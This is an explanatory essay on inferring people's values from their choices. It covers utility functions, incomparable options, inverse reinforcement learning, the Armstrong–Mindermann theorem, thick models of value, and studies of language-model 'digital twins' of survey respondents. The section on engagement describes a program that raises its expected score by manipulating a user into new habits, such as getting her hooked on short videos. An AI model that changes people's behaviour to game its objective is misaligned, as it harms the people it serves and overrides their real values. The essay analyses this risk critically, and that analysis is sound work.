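A utility function represents someone's preferences if it gives higher numbers to the things she prefers. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists if her preferences meet four conditions. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states them for lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

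- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers B to A, she also prefers a chance of B to the same chance of A, provided that whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

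Suppose the best outcome for Ruth is to take the job and thrive, the worst is to take it and hate it, and staying is in between. The best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, there is some chance of thriving at which she would be indifferent between taking the job and staying. If that chance is 70 per cent, staying has a utility of 0.7. The function then predicts that she will refuse the job if she puts her chance of thriving at 60 per cent, because taking it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is less than 0.7.

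The 0.7 depends on Ruth's willingness to take risks as well as on her ranking, so it doesn't mean that staying would give her seven-tenths of the pleasure of thriving. A timid person who is lukewarm about her home town could have the same 0.7 as a bold person who loves hers. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling every number and adding 10 would change none of the predictions, so we can't learn anything by comparing Ruth's 0.7 with her brother's. If the options involve no risk, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist, but its numbers show only the order of her preferences.

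### Why Miriam gets vaccinated

A utility function also leaves out a person's reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values the vaccine because she values being free of flu. A program that infers her values from this choice might represent being vaccinated as rewarding to her in itself.

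The missing "because" makes a difference to predictions. De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of an outcome *o* as

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

where *r*(*o*) is what the outcome is worth to the person in itself, and each Impact is the difference she expects it to make to some other thing, *x*, that she values. Suppose Miriam values a winter without flu at 100 and a winter with flu at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she doesn't value the vaccine for itself, it is worth 0.96 × 100 − 0.90 × 100 = 6 to her. If a doctor then tells her that she is already immune, its value falls to 0. Someone who had recorded only that vaccination is worth 6 to Miriam would still expect her at the clinic next autumn.

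If we know how a person's values depend on one another, we can also predict her attitude to things she has never faced. De Font-Reaulx does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that this cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because most people value their health and scorpions threaten it. This prediction does not require any record of how the cousin has behaved towards scorpions.

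An economist could reply that vaccination shouldn't have its own utility. She could assign utilities only to having and not having flu, then use Miriam's beliefs about the vaccine to work out how much vaccination is worth to her. This works, but the economist has to decide which outcomes Miriam values for themselves, and she can't tell that from a visit to the clinic. The same problem arises with Ruth, who may visit her father for his company, out of duty, or because his house is on her way home. These explanations fit the same visits but lead to different predictions about what she would do if he moved in with her brother.

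### Two careers and a thousand dollars

In cases like Ruth's, the condition philosophers have questioned most is completeness. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) considers a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. But adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary doesn't seem to make that career better than the philosopher's. This small-improvement argument implies that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good either. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each career a number, and given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

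The argument is about which career is better, but a similar one applies to preferences. Ruth may have no preference between going and staying, and still have none if the firm adds £1,000 to its offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, decision theorists discussed this version as early as the 1950s, and Joseph Raz later used the example of a lawyer and a clarinettist.

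One objection is that either career may be better and we can't tell which. Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because she has tasted both drinks and is the authority on how they taste to her. The argument is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, since nobody can sample two whole careers before choosing.

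Another objection is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and perhaps the legal career is a borderline case of being better than the philosophical one. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule this out, so she argues against the vagueness explanation separately. Her own view is that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. To show that things on a par are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, and she thinks one small step along the series can't turn a possible comparison into an impossible one. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.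 Chang admits that this reasoning looks suspiciously like the old puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, but she denies that it contains the same mistake.

Inferring values from choices can go wrong whichever view of parity is right. Ruth has to answer by Friday even if she has no preference. If she accepts, an observer who sees only her choice will record that she values the job more, which may be false. More choices would help. If she still wavered after the firm improved its offer slightly, that would suggest a gap in her preferences rather than exact indifference.

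### Using many utility functions at once

A natural reply is to represent Ruth with a set of utility functions. She then prefers one option to another only if every function ranks the first higher, and she has no preference where the functions disagree.

Her brother's rule shows how this works. Suppose Ruth earns £50,000 and the firm offers £95,000, but she would see her father on 2 evenings a month instead of 22. If each £1,000 of salary counts as 1 point, the job gains 45 points for money and loses 20 × *b* for the evenings, where *b* is the weight on one evening. The job scores higher than staying if *b* is below 2.25. But suppose Ruth can only narrow *b* down to between 1.5 and 3. Some weights in that range favour the job and others favour staying, so the set gives no preference. Raising the offer by £1,000 moves the threshold only to 2.3, which leaves the choice open, as in the small-improvement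 argument. Raising it by £20,000 instead moves the threshold to 3.25, and every function in the set then favours the job.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend representations of this general kind, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. They want software to show people where a choice is hard instead of hiding the difficulty in a total. They also cite two experimental studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. This interpretation fits a set of functions well, because each function can stand for one permissible way of weighing Ruth's evenings against her salary.

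The reply handles the salary example well but has two weaknesses. The range for *b* has sharp ends, so an extra £15,000 would leave Ruth without a settled preference but an extra £15,001 would give her one. That is hardly more realistic than a single exact weight. The set also treats all gaps in preference alike, although a person has a view of how two options compare if they are on a par and can't compare them if they are incomparable. Chang objects that the incomplete rankings some theorists favour still don't capture all the attitudes a rational person can have towards her options.

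Hibbard defends ordinary utility functions by arguing that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose. If its preferences are incomplete, it may have no way to decide between two actions. If they are not transitive, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that every option loses to another. He also thinks people exaggerate how many things can't be compared, since societies routinely decide how much to spend on education and health care. In his view, powerful AI will force such choices on us, and if we leave any preferences unspecified, some non-human process will make the decision.

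This is a good argument about designing a machine that must always act, but a weak one about what Ruth prefers. She can choose without complete preferences by following a simple rule, which is to pick any option that is not worse than another. The rule has a known problem. A musician might switch to a legal career because neither career is better, and then, for the same reason, to a musical career slightly worse than her first. She might then pay to get her original career back, and end up where she started but poorer. John Broome answers that earlier decisions should constrain later ones unless the person disowns them. Hibbard also compares a person who lacks a preference to a voter who knows nothing about two candidates, but Chang's coffee drinker knows everything relevant and still has no preference.

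### From behaviour to values

Even if a single utility function would do, someone still has to find it. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes what a person does and searches for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, the program needs an assumption about how people turn their values into actions. The simplest assumption is that they always do what they value most, but people make mistakes, so researchers usually allow for some randomness:

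P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × U(*c*))

The probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility U. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the option she values most.

Suppose Joan eats a slice of cake on nine nights out of ten and says every morning that she regrets it. Under this formula, the odds of nine to one imply that

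β × [U(cake) − U(no cake)] = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The data determine only the product of β, which measures how reliably she chooses, and the difference in utility. She might value cake a little more and choose very reliably, or value it a lot more and choose erratically. But as long as β is positive, cake has the higher utility, because the formula allows only for random slips and can't account for a mistake she makes nine times out of ten. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that real mistakes are often systematic, as when people overweight losses or respond to how someone words a question.

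A reward function also can't express the value of keeping a promise unless the description of the situation includes the promise, because it scores each action in each situation and adds up the scores over time. A utility function over whole histories can, but its flexibility makes values harder to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, we can explain her purchases by saying she likes apples more, or by a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence. The second explanation fits perfectly, but a shopkeeper would learn nothing from it about what she wants.

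### The theorem and the nightly cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of problem is general. They describe a person by her policy, her reward function and her planner. Her policy is the complete rule for what she does in every situation. Her reward function gives the value she places on each action in each situation. Her planner turns the reward function into the policy, and includes all her skill, laziness and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if the planner turns that reward function into exactly that policy.

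Suppose that Joan now eats the cake every night and still says every morning that she regrets it. Three very different accounts of her are consistent with what she does and says.

A maximiser always takes the action with the highest value. We can model Joan as one by assigning a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This model implies that she values both eating cake at night and complaining about it in the morning, and that neither is a mistake.

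An ignorer does what Joan does, whatever her values are. It fits any reward function, including one that gives 0 to everything, so she might care about nothing.

A minimiser always takes the action with the lowest value. This model fits Joan's choices if whatever she does has a value of −1 and everything else has a value of 0. It implies that she hates both the cake and the complaining, and chooses them because she hates them.

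| Account of Joan | Value of eating cake | Value of not eating it | Prediction for tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Ignorer | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Cake |

Most people would prefer a more ordinary account that also fits, in which Joan values her health, likes cake somewhat less, and gives in to temptation at night. But every account that fits has an opposite that also fits, in which the sign of every value is reversed and the planner reverses the signs back before using them. We therefore can't tell from Joan's behaviour whether she values her health but is weak-willed, or wants to ruin it but plans as if she valued it.

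The ignorer is enough to prove the first part of the theorem. It produces Joan's policy from any reward function, so her behaviour is consistent with every set of values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is without some further assumption.

The result matters to anyone who has to act on Joan's behalf. Suppose an assistant must either stock her fridge with cake or throw the cake out, and each outcome could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. The worst mistake would leave her 2 worse off. By tossing a coin, the assistant can limit the expected loss to 1 whatever Joan's values are, but no strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a more general 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It shows that if an agent knows nothing about the true reward function, then whatever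 the agent does, there is some reward function on which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

### Why more data and simplicity don't help

More observation would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows Joan's full policy. The policy covers what she would do in every situation, including those that never arise, such as a night when the bakery is closed or a year when her doctor warns her about her heart. The maximiser, the ignorer and the minimiser all match it in every situation. They also match whatever she says, because speech is part of her behaviour. Her regret is evidence about her values only if we assume that people's regrets tend to be sincere and well founded.

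Some other ambiguities are easier to deal with. Adding a constant to every value doesn't matter, because the ranking stays the same. If an observer knows that someone acts optimally, seeing her act in many different environments can settle much of what she values. But here the observer doesn't know how rational Joan is, and can't learn it by seeing her act in more environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest theory that fits the data, doesn't rule out the maximiser and the minimiser, even though both look contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function.

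The argument has two steps. First, given a planner and reward function that fit, a very short extra piece of program can produce Joan's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Second, given the policy, only a few more lines are needed to build the maximiser, the ignorer or the minimiser. These odd accounts are therefore nearly as simple as any account that fits can be.

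Suppose the shortest program for Joan's policy has 1,000,000 characters, applying a planner to a reward function takes 50, and building one of the odd accounts from that program takes another 200. Then any account that fits her policy needs at least 999,950 characters, and each odd account needs at most 1,000,200. The sensible account of Joan can therefore be at most 250 characters shorter than the odd ones.

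Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is actually longer, mainly because it must contain a great deal of information about how far each of Joan's actions falls short of what she values. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this bias and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and that even one person may change her mind after hearing an argument. They acknowledge that this is not a proof, which would need a precise definition of "sensible", and such a definition would probably already solve the problem.

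The opposite account is a harder problem for Occam's razor than the conjecture suggests. Reversing all the signs twice takes very little code, so the health-loving Joan and the health-hating Joan are about equally simple even if the conjecture is false. A rule that always favoured the shorter program might still select one of them, but only because of a difference of a few characters, and which one is shorter could depend on the programming language.

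### What the proof assumes about programming languages

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account of Joan and every other account takes millions of characters. In that language, Occam's razor would favor that account and the theorem would fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations have short descriptions, such as applying a planner to a reward function, reversing signs, and choosing the action with the highest value. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, so the result is less absolute than a theorem in arithmetic. But this gap is of little use to a modeller, because she would already have to know which account is sensible to design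 a language in which that account is short.

Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure also counts the program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the maximiser, the ignorer and the minimiser, since each puts nearly all its complexity in one of the two. But a model could then use the ignorer for half of Joan's life and the maximiser for the other half, which would spread the complexity more evenly without explaining her any better.

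### What people assume about one another

Joan's friends can easily tell that she would like to eat less cake, and they tend to agree about it, with only her behaviour as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as support for their conclusion, although it seems to count against the theorem. If behaviour and simplicity are not enough, yet people reach similar conclusions, then people must share further assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include views about what it is to act reasonably. Examples might be that people mostly try to get what they value, and that someone who repeatedly regrets an action has probably made a mistake.

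The theorem allows a modeller to build such assumptions into a program, but it shows that the program's conclusions about Joan will rest partly on them. In some cases the choice of assumption decides the answer. One friend may take Joan's regret at face value. Another may think that she expresses it because people expect a woman of her age to watch her weight, and that she is perfectly happy with the cake. The friends share most of their assumptions but differ on how much her words count against her actions.

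Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more systematic assumption, which they call resource rationality. It holds that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so many apparent failures are sensible shortcuts. Joan may eat the cake out of habit, for example, because the habit saves her from planning every evening when she is tired. The approach gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about longer, so what she plans on a quiet Sunday would count more than what she does at nine at night. It also makes the minimiser very implausible, since always finding the worst option would take as much thought as finding the best.

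They suggest that this may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail as a criterion. That seems right for the most absurd accounts, but resource rationality is itself the kind of assumption about how people reason that Armstrong and Mindermann say modellers need. It also moves the target from what Joan does towards what she would do if she were more thoughtful and better informed, which is a different thing for a model to be faithful to.

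### Looking inside

Another reply is that we don't have to limit ourselves to a person's outward behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely combination of cards can beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She bets instead of folding. She may want to win his money, or she may want to win his affection and hope to flatter him by losing a large pot to him. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, but betting is consistent with both.

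If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. It might show that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets if it is above a half, in which case she evidently wants money. Or it might show that she estimates her chance from Bob's manner and bets if it is below a half, in which case she evidently wants to gain Bob's favor by losing. So two agents who act alike can reach their decisions differently, and that difference can be evidence of what they value.

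But this depends on the labels in the code being accurate. A line called "chance of winning" might calculate something else. A brain has no labels, so a scientist who found that a certain signal rose whenever Joan saw cake would still have to decide whether it represented value, craving or mere recognition. The evidence from inside her brain could make some accounts much more plausible than others, but interpreting it would again require assumptions about how a brain represents values.

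### Thick models of value

Some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept because it means only that a person puts one option ahead of another, whether because she tends to choose it, likes it more, or judges it better overall. Thick concepts such as honesty, beauty or health both describe something and evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates her options separately by each concept that matters to her. She then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked, and finally she decides. On this account, Ruth constructs her preference between the two jobs from her views about family, money and work, and a model should represent those views as well as the preference.

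*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea under the name "thick models of value". Edelman and colleagues object that a record of preferences mixes values with habits, addictions, fashions and pressure from other people. If someone puts her career before her relationships, for instance, the record looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family has pushed her into it. Economists have tried to solve this by excluding choices that people make because of addiction or error. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone has to decide what counts as addiction or error, and a ranking of options doesn't help them decide. Correcting preferences for ignorance and bias has the same problem.

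They also don't think it is enough to write values down in ordinary language, as some AI companies do in lists of principles for their systems. An instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whether a program should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. People describing their own values freely may also fall back on slogans such as "family values", which can express political loyalty as much as anything they care about.

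A thick model limits what can count as a value but leaves open which values a person has. Edelman and colleagues describe one method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and records what they pay attention to when they choose in a way that is meaningful to them. If Ruth said she wanted to be a good daughter, the interviewer might ask what she notices on a good evening with her father. She might mention whether he laughs, or whether he tells her something about her mother she hadn't heard before. These details would help predict whether a weekly phone call could replace the visits, while her choice and the phrase "a good daughter" would not.

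The method counts something as a value only if it is part of living well, and excludes things, such as getting rich, that are merely useful for something else. This is a reasonable way to separate Ruth's love for her father from her interest in the salary. But the model would also exclude wealth for someone who sincerely cared about it for its own sake, and the modeller would have to defend that. Thick models therefore still need the kind of assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary, but the assumption is explicit, so Ruth can at least object to it. Edelman and colleagues accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

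### Engagement as a proxy

Many companies already infer people's values from their choices on a very large scale. A social media company that ranks posts by engagement shows each user the posts she is most likely to click on, comment on or spend time with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that researchers who design such systems often presume that these are also the posts she finds most rewarding. In effect, these researchers treat the user as a maximiser. If Joan scrolls for two hours every night, they assume she wanted to, even if she regrets it in the morning.

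Engagement is a good proxy for some purposes. A company that wants to predict the next click can check its predictions within seconds, and its model may be very faithful to that target. Edelman and colleagues argue that problems start when people higher up use the same numbers for other purposes. A user may come to the site for meaningful contact with friends. The ranking system records this as engagement, managers count it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. At each stage, the number is a weaker indication of whether she found the contact she came for. This argument explains how information is lost but doesn't measure how much. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the posts a ranking system selects for people with the posts those people say they want to see.

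The inference is also less reliable because the feed can change the behaviour the company draws it from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a program that can alter what a person does, through manipulative advertising or something more drastic. Her clicks alone then can't distinguish between at least two explanations of her behaviour. She may be acting rationally on values that apply in her new situation, or her values may be unchanged and the program has pushed her into acting against them.

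A program that assigns some probability to each of these accounts can get its highest expected score by changing the user. Suppose it scores 10 if it leaves her alone. If it gets her hooked on short videos, it scores 100 if she now truly values them and 8 if she doesn't. Even if the program gives the first possibility only a 5 per cent chance, the expected score from hooking her is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, which is higher than 10. These numbers are invented, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pattern is likely to arise whenever some alternative values are easy to satisfy and satisfying them sacrifices little of what the person values now.

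The proxy can also mislead without any deliberate act. If Ruth lingers over posts about caring for elderly parents, a feed ranked by engagement will show her more of them, whether they comfort her or keep her awake.

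## Language-model copies of individual survey respondents

A social media feed infers what Ruth values from her clicks, but a language model can use a much richer record, such as the transcript of a long interview with her or her answers to hundreds of survey questions. It can then answer new questions as she would. Researchers call such a model of one real person a digital twin. The twin produces answers directly, so nobody has to write down a value function for it or decide in advance whether salary or free evenings matter more.

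Companies sell digital twins for market research, and researchers have proposed them for uses from trying out survey questions to making decisions for patients who can't speak for themselves. Nearly all the tests so far compare a twin's answers with answers that the person it copies gave but the researchers withheld from the twin.

### A two-hour interview

The best-known test is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The current, revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from 2026. An automated interviewer with a synthetic voice talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories, then about topics such as arrests in the family, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire,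 and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which shows how consistent people's own responses are.

To make a twin, the researchers put a person's transcript, her survey answers or both into the model's prompt and told it to imitate her. They removed her answer to the question they were asking the twin, and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. On the remaining 150, a twin's answer counted as correct only if it was the same option the person had picked.

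| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | As a share of retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin with the interview and the survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Knowing facts such as a person's age, race and political orientation hardly improves the model's accuracy over guessing the most common answer, but the interview adds nine percentage points. Most of that gain remains when the model has much less to read. The interview twins still matched 67.1 per cent of the answers after a random 80 per cent of the transcript was removed. They matched 68.7 per cent when the researchers replaced the transcript with a bulleted summary, so the content of the interviews mattered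 more than the wording.

Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For example, someone who says she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. That inference is sound, but it concerns her circumstances, and a language-model copy of her could make many like it without representing anything she cares about.

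Twins given more information about a person seem to resemble that person in particular. For 200 participants, the researchers also had the model answer the questions without any personal information. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with these generic answers 75 per cent of the time and with their own person's answers 61 per cent of the time. Twins given the interview and the survey agreed with the generic answers 64 per cent of the time and with their own person's answers 73 per cent of the time.

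### What a percentage of retest agreement hides

The 2024 version of the study reported that the twins reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own. Later papers often cite this number, which readers can easily mistake for the share of answers the twins got right. The same calculation now gives 92 per cent for the twins, but it gives 75 per cent for a method that always picks the most common answer without using any information about the individual.

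A fairer measure starts from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, which is 59.3 per cent. Retest agreement is 79.5 per cent, which leaves 20.2 points to gain. The best twins gain 13.5 of those points, or about two-thirds. Twins with only demographic facts gain 1.1 points, about a twentieth, although their accuracy is 76 per cent of retest agreement.

Retest agreement isn't really a ceiling on a model's accuracy either. Suppose Ruth is unsure about a yes-or-no question and would say yes nine times out of ten. The chance that two of her answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A program that always answered yes for her would be right 90 per cent of the time, or about 110 per cent of her retest agreement, even though it would capture none of her doubt.

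### Games for real money

The interviews didn't help predict what people did with money in the five games. In one game, a player divides a sum between herself and another player, who has no say. Others test whether players trust a partner or contribute to a common pot. Each choice was put on a scale from 0 to 1. The demographic twins were wrong by 0.27 on average, and the twins with interview and survey by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21.

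The twins' choices were closer than people's to those of a player who only wanted to maximise her earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how these affect their behaviour when something is at stake. If so, this matters a good deal for Ruth, because the job offer resembles the games more than the survey. Her twin might correctly report that she puts family first and still be bad at predicting what she does on Friday.

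The twins' political attitudes also follow ideology more closely than the participants' do. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the most detailed twins. If Ruth's opinions don't all come from the same party, her twin's opinions are likely to fit one party better than hers do.

Three of the researchers (Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein) founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made revisions after it was founded.

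### Nineteen new studies at Columbia

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mostly at Columbia University, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, spending and other topics. They invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job, and put the same questions to their digital twins.

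| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 0.748 can't be compared directly with the 72.8 per cent in the other study, because the two numbers measure different things. Park and colleagues count exact matches. Peng and colleagues give partial credit, by dividing the distance between the two answers by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833 on Peng's measure and 0 on Park's. If people's answers are spread evenly over that scale, random guessing scores 14 per cent on exact matches and 0.62 with partial credit, so 0.748 is much less impressive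 than it looks.

The correlations can mislead in a similar way. The 2024 version of the interview study calculated a correlation across questions for each person, which was much higher than 0.197. Suppose nearly everyone rates family high, neighbours in the middle and Congress low. Twins that all answered 9, 6 and 3 would correlate well with almost anybody's answers. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and tested whether people with higher answers had twins with higher answers, so twins that all gave the same answers would score zero.

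Twins' predictions can rank people better without getting closer to anyone's actual answers. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each answer by one point. Twins with the full data might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but still misses each answer by one point. In the Columbia studies, the earlier answers led to this kind of improvement, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197 but leaving accuracy unchanged.

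The twins' errors were systematic. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were more likely than the people they copied to say that people can be trusted, that they would pay taxes for health care, and that they would accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. They did worse on questions where one answer is more respectable than the other, which would include "Would you leave your father for more money?", apparently because they favoured the respectable answer.

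The language model may not be the only problem, since 500 answers about personality and spending may not contain much information about whether someone will share an article. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data, together with other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 people to learn from, the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29.

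### Copies of individuals or copies of the average

People give similar answers to many survey questions, so a program can score well by predicting what most people say. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested how much of the twins' success comes from this.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to live near one's parents, from 0 to 100. The average answer is 60 and Ruth answers 85, so her deviation is 25. If she answers 81 a month later, most of the deviation has lasted and the rest is noise. Part of the lasting deviation may come from a habit of giving high ratings to everything, and the remainder reflects her view on this question. A program that predicted 60 for everybody would be 25 points off for Ruth, but its average score would still look respectable because it would be much closer for most other people.

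Ahn and colleagues compared published twins with a program that predicts the average answer for everyone. The program scored higher in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In a reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, the average answer reached 92.6 per cent of retest accuracy and the twins 89.0 per cent. The comparison slightly disadvantages the twins, because nobody can calculate an average until other people have answered the question, and companies want twins mainly for questions that nobody has answered yet. But it fairly tests whether a twin contains much information about its own person.

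In the dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about 61 per cent of the variation in their deviations was stable. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5 per cent. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Asking Ruth a question once is therefore far more informative about her answer to it than hundreds of her answers to other questions.

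Extra training on human answers made the twins' answers in the Columbia studies almost as varied as people's, but the twins recovered even less of what was specific to each person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* how twins can match a group's averages and spread without matching the individuals in it. Shuffling the names attached to the twins would leave the averages and spread unchanged, even if every twin were then assigned to the wrong person. In their own tests, twins could reproduce an average effect while giving little information about who differed from the average.

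Other evaluations from 2026 mostly agree. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had models predict answers that members of a Dutch household panel gave from 2023 onwards. With no personal information, a model matched 47.8 per cent of the answers to the panel's regular surveys. The best digital twin, a model given a person's profile and relevant earlier answers, matched 53.6 per cent. The twins improved the fit to the overall spread of answers much more, and did worst on people with unusual patterns of answers. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models use people's Facebook posts to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. The posts didn't consistently help, and the predictions were weakest for people at the extremes of a trait, though the models were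 older ones such as GPT-4.

The most favourable result comes from Germany. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running national survey. The twins were 78.8 per cent accurate, with partial credit, and the correlation across people was 0.59, three times that in the Columbia studies. However, the twins predicted other answers from the same survey, which covers matters such as work, family and household equipment. This is probably easier than predicting reactions to a new experiment.

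The similarity between a twin's input and what it has to predict may also explain why the interview twins did so clearly better than guessing the most common answer. They were given people's views on many social questions and had to predict their views on others. Ahn and colleagues found the same contrast within a single dataset. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins accounted for 13.4 of the roughly 56 percentage points of variation that were stable and specific to the question. On 29 other questions, they accounted for 0.4 of about 50. A newer model may explain some of the rest of the interview twins' advantage. Exact-match scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the twins given both interview and survey also beat the average on the personality questionnaire, where Park and colleagues measured the size of the errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, these twins were off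 by 0.47, compared with 0.65 for predicting the average for everyone.

A model can predict a person's choices better from less information if that information is relevant. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, predicted whether people would buy certain products. They replaced the full survey history with answers to seven questions about self-restraint in spending and a taste for unusual brands, plus a rule for when each mattered. Accuracy rose from 57.3 to 62.3 per cent in one round of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 per cent in the other. People's own answers were consistent 85 per cent of the time. The test covered only 30 people and 20 products, but it suggests that a twin would predict Ruth's decision better from a short conversation about her father than from a long, general one.

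A twin can also be designed to be recognisable. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) describes a test in which seven people who have been friends with someone for at least three years rank several replies by how likely they are to come from that person. This test suits a program meant to write messages in Ruth's style, but a twin could pass it by copying her jokes and still wrongly predict whether she would move.

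### Suppose the twin were perfect

All these failures might disappear with better models and data. Some philosophers think that if a twin answered every question exactly as Ruth would, in any circumstances, and predicted everything she would do, it would leave out nothing about what she values.

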